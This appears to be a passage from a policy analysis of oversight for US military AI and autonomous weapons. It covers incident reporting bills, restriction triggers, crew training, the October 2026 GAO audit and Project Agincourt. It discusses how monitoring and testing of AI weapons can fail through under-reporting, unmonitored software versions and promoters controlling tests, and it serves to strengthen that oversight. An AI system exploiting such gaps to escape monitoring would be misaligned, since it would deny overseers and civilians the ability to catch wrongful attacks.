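Congress is considering something similar for military AI in two bills, neither of which is law yet. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill includes a "centralized incident reporting repository", according to Breaking Defense (2026). Liang reports that it would hold data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House bill has its own programme for AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which MeriTalk says would cover everything from development to operation.

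Reporting systems usually fail because people stop using them. The person who knows most about a near miss is often the one who caused it, and will keep quiet if reports affect promotions. Crews will probably also report less if their commander demands fewer near misses. Reports may increase because crews trust the reporting system, even if the weapon has not become more dangerous.

Military reporting can also miss errors that endanger or kill civilians. A friendly pilot will complain if a missile passes close by, but a family in enemy territory may never know that a drone nearly attacked their bus. If the drone destroys the bus, its operator may record a successful strike on a vehicle. To find these errors, analysts would have to supplement the force's own records with satellite images, press reports and the findings of outside organisations, and someone would have to be willing to accept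 that a reported success was a mistake.

Exemptions could keep much of the useful data out of the repository. The committee's text largely follows the Coons-Reed bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). That bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attacks by firing at equipment, such as missiles and aircraft. If the same exemption applied to the repository, it would leave out air-defence systems like Patriot, which have produced the best-documented wrongful attacks.

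### When to retest or withdraw a weapon

A commander who needs a weapon can usually find a reason to wait for more data before restricting it. A force can make this harder by agreeing beforehand on what will trigger a restriction. For example, a force might expect two near misses a month from a fleet working as approved, and agree to restrict and retest the weapon after any month with six or more. If nothing changes, chance alone will trigger a restriction about once every five years. If an update triples the real rate to six a month, the chance of a trigger is 55% each month, and the average wait is about two months. But if crews report only half of those near misses, the monthly chance falls to 8% and the average wait rises to about a year.

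Dates and software changes can also trigger a review. Under the Coons-Reed bill in the U.S. Senate, nobody could field an autonomous weapon without a way to monitor changes in its surroundings, data and use, and each approval would last three years. That is short for a warship but very long for a drone with weekly updates, which would go through about 156 versions in that time. The bill also extends an approval to any "substantially similar variant". Each weekly version may closely resemble the one before it, while the last may have little in common with the first. The bill does require appropriate tests of changes, so developers could not update the weapon unchecked. But a force should compare each version with the one that officials approved as well as with the previous one.

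Any trigger for withdrawing a weapon can fail in heavy fighting, because that is when faults are most likely to appear and when users most need the weapon. The rule should therefore include a step short of withdrawal, such as requiring an operator to approve each shot until engineers have found the cause of the fault. If a commander needs to override the trigger, a more senior official should have to sign a permission that expires.

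### Crews and measures of success

Operators of a system that is rarely wrong need regular practice at correcting it. *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), a U.S. Senate committee's full defence bill, includes an assessment of how AI affects soldiers' skills and readiness. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that soldiers need to recognise when not to hand a decision to a machine.

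Airport X-ray operators stay alert partly because the software sometimes shows them a fake image of a weapon. An air-defence unit could do the same with false labels during quiet shifts, and would learn how often its crews catch them. But someone could mistake a test for an attack, or the reverse. In October 1962 a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile launch from Cuba after someone ran a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon. A unit should therefore inject false labels only when its launchers can't fire and another battery is covering the area.

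What commanders reward matters as much as training. Suppose two drones each fly 100 missions. The first destroys 60 enemy vehicles and makes three wrongful attacks, while the second destroys 52 and makes none. A force that counts only destroyed vehicles will buy the first. If it treats a wrongful attack as five times as bad as a missed vehicle, and so subtracts five points for each one, the first drone scores 45 and the second 52.

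A unit can lower its count of wrongful attacks by investigating fewer strikes. The force should therefore publish, at least internally, how many strikes it investigated, and let people outside the unit choose some of them at random. The usual measures of military AI leave out errors. For example, U.S. Senate Bill 4784 would have the Pentagon brief Congress each year on how staff use its general AI platform, including the number of daily users and the average length of their prompts, but none of the measures it lists counts wrong answers. This omission matters less for an office tool than for a weapon, but it is how an organisation learns to treat heavy use as success.

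### The October 2026 audit

The Government Accountability Office's audit of 14 October, *Artificial Intelligence*, gives some idea of how well the Pentagon maintains its existing safeguards. The department's Responsible AI programme is based on six tenets from a 2021 memo and a 2022 plan with 64 tasks, 29 of which were still incomplete as of April 2026. Seven of the ten posts in the division responsible were empty, and officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill them during a reorganisation.

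The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services are supposed to share what they learn, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI, according to Military Times. Four parts of the department had problems then that they thought collaboration would have eased. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) recounts that Air Force officials, for instance, had trouble getting other components' methods while building their own oversight. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter, so it could lapse again. The department agreed to write one and address staffing, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

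The lapse looks like practical drift in an office. Nobody seems to have decided that coordination was unnecessary, but each month other work was more urgent. The programme is also easy to neglect because its tenets are set out in a memo rather than in binding instructions. The meaning of Responsible AI has also shifted. GAO notes that under Hegseth's January strategy, it includes using models free from suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. That determines who controls a model but has little to do with how often it makes mistakes.

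The auditors also surveyed ten components, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, about one AI project each. When asked whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after fielding, seven officials said yes and three did not know, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The survey ran from June to August 2025, before the January strategy.

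The department counted 378 AI projects in February. If the ten projects had been a random sample, the share whose officials did not know about monitoring could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is greater. "Don't know" may mean only that a project was at an early stage, and an official who answered "yes" could be wrong.

Three of the ten people who answered did not know how the Pentagon would monitor their AI projects, which is enough to show that this knowledge is not universal among those running them. The counts of unfinished tasks and empty posts are firmer evidence because they cover the whole programme, not just a sample. But the tasks vary in importance, and the total doesn't show whether completing the 29 unfinished ones would have prevented an accident.

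### Project Agincourt

According to officials, the job of the division that runs Responsible AI was both to build trust through testing and monitoring and to speed up adoption and streamline the rules. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the AI office above the division from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering, whose main job is developing technology. Hegseth now plans to combine promoting AI and testing it on a much larger scale.

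On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer, and created Project Agincourt to set it up. According to Vincent, the project aims to have the command working by 1 October 2027 and to choose a commander for the president to nominate by 7 January. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", among other things. Vincent's account of the mission does not mention unintended engagements.

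The office that coordinates investment in autonomous systems would also shape testing priorities and handle development testing, according to the National Law Review. A joint task force would be responsible for operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate committee's defence bill would give authority over operational tests to a similar command, though a committee staff member quoted by Breaking Defense called this only "some test and evaluation authorities". Much of the plan may need legislation, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about whether Congress will support it.

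One argument for joining the roles is speed. A drone's software may change several times before an outside office has written its report, whereas operators who test a weapon and then take it to war can tell developers the next day what went wrong. MeriTalk reports that the project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, promised in a letter of 19 October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut". They also wrote that no system would be declared ready on paper. If they keep to that, they would improve on programmes that survived for years despite poor results in the field.

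The US Navy's Naval Reactors organisation is a good precedent. It designs the reactors for American submarines and carriers, oversees their operation and regulates their safety. By its own account, it has never had a reactor accident. It has deep expertise and a director who serves for eight years and so has to deal with the consequences of earlier decisions. But a reactor's crew sleeps a few metres from it, which gives everyone involved a strong motive to be careful. That motive is weaker with an autonomous weapon, because the people it attacks by mistake are mostly not the ones operating it.

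Civilian experience supports separating promotion from regulation. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for American nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974, after critics complained that it put promotion first. Congress created the Pentagon's operational test office out of a similar concern about the military services. An Autonomous Warfare Command would have the same conflict of interest. Its leaders would need successes to justify a new budget, and they would decide which tests to run and which failures to call unrepresentative.

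Combat results won't correct this bias by themselves. If a drone misses its target, the unit that launched it will soon complain to the command. If it hits the wrong vehicle, the command may hear nothing, or may count the hit as a kill. Competition on the battlefield will therefore improve effectiveness much more reliably than safety.

A sensible division of responsibility would let the command run its own development tests and trials with troops, because speed matters most there and the testers need to work with the users. An office outside the command should receive the raw data, choose some of the tests and judge the evidence on wrongful attacks. It should also be able to restrict a weapon when an agreed condition is met, unless a senior official signs an override.

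Separation can fail too. An outside office may lack the staff to read the data, as the cuts to the operational test office suggest, or know so little about current operations that commanders ignore it. Developers may also see safety as someone else's job. SUBSAFE limits that problem by making the programme manager responsible for safety as well, but the manager cannot decide alone what is safe enough.
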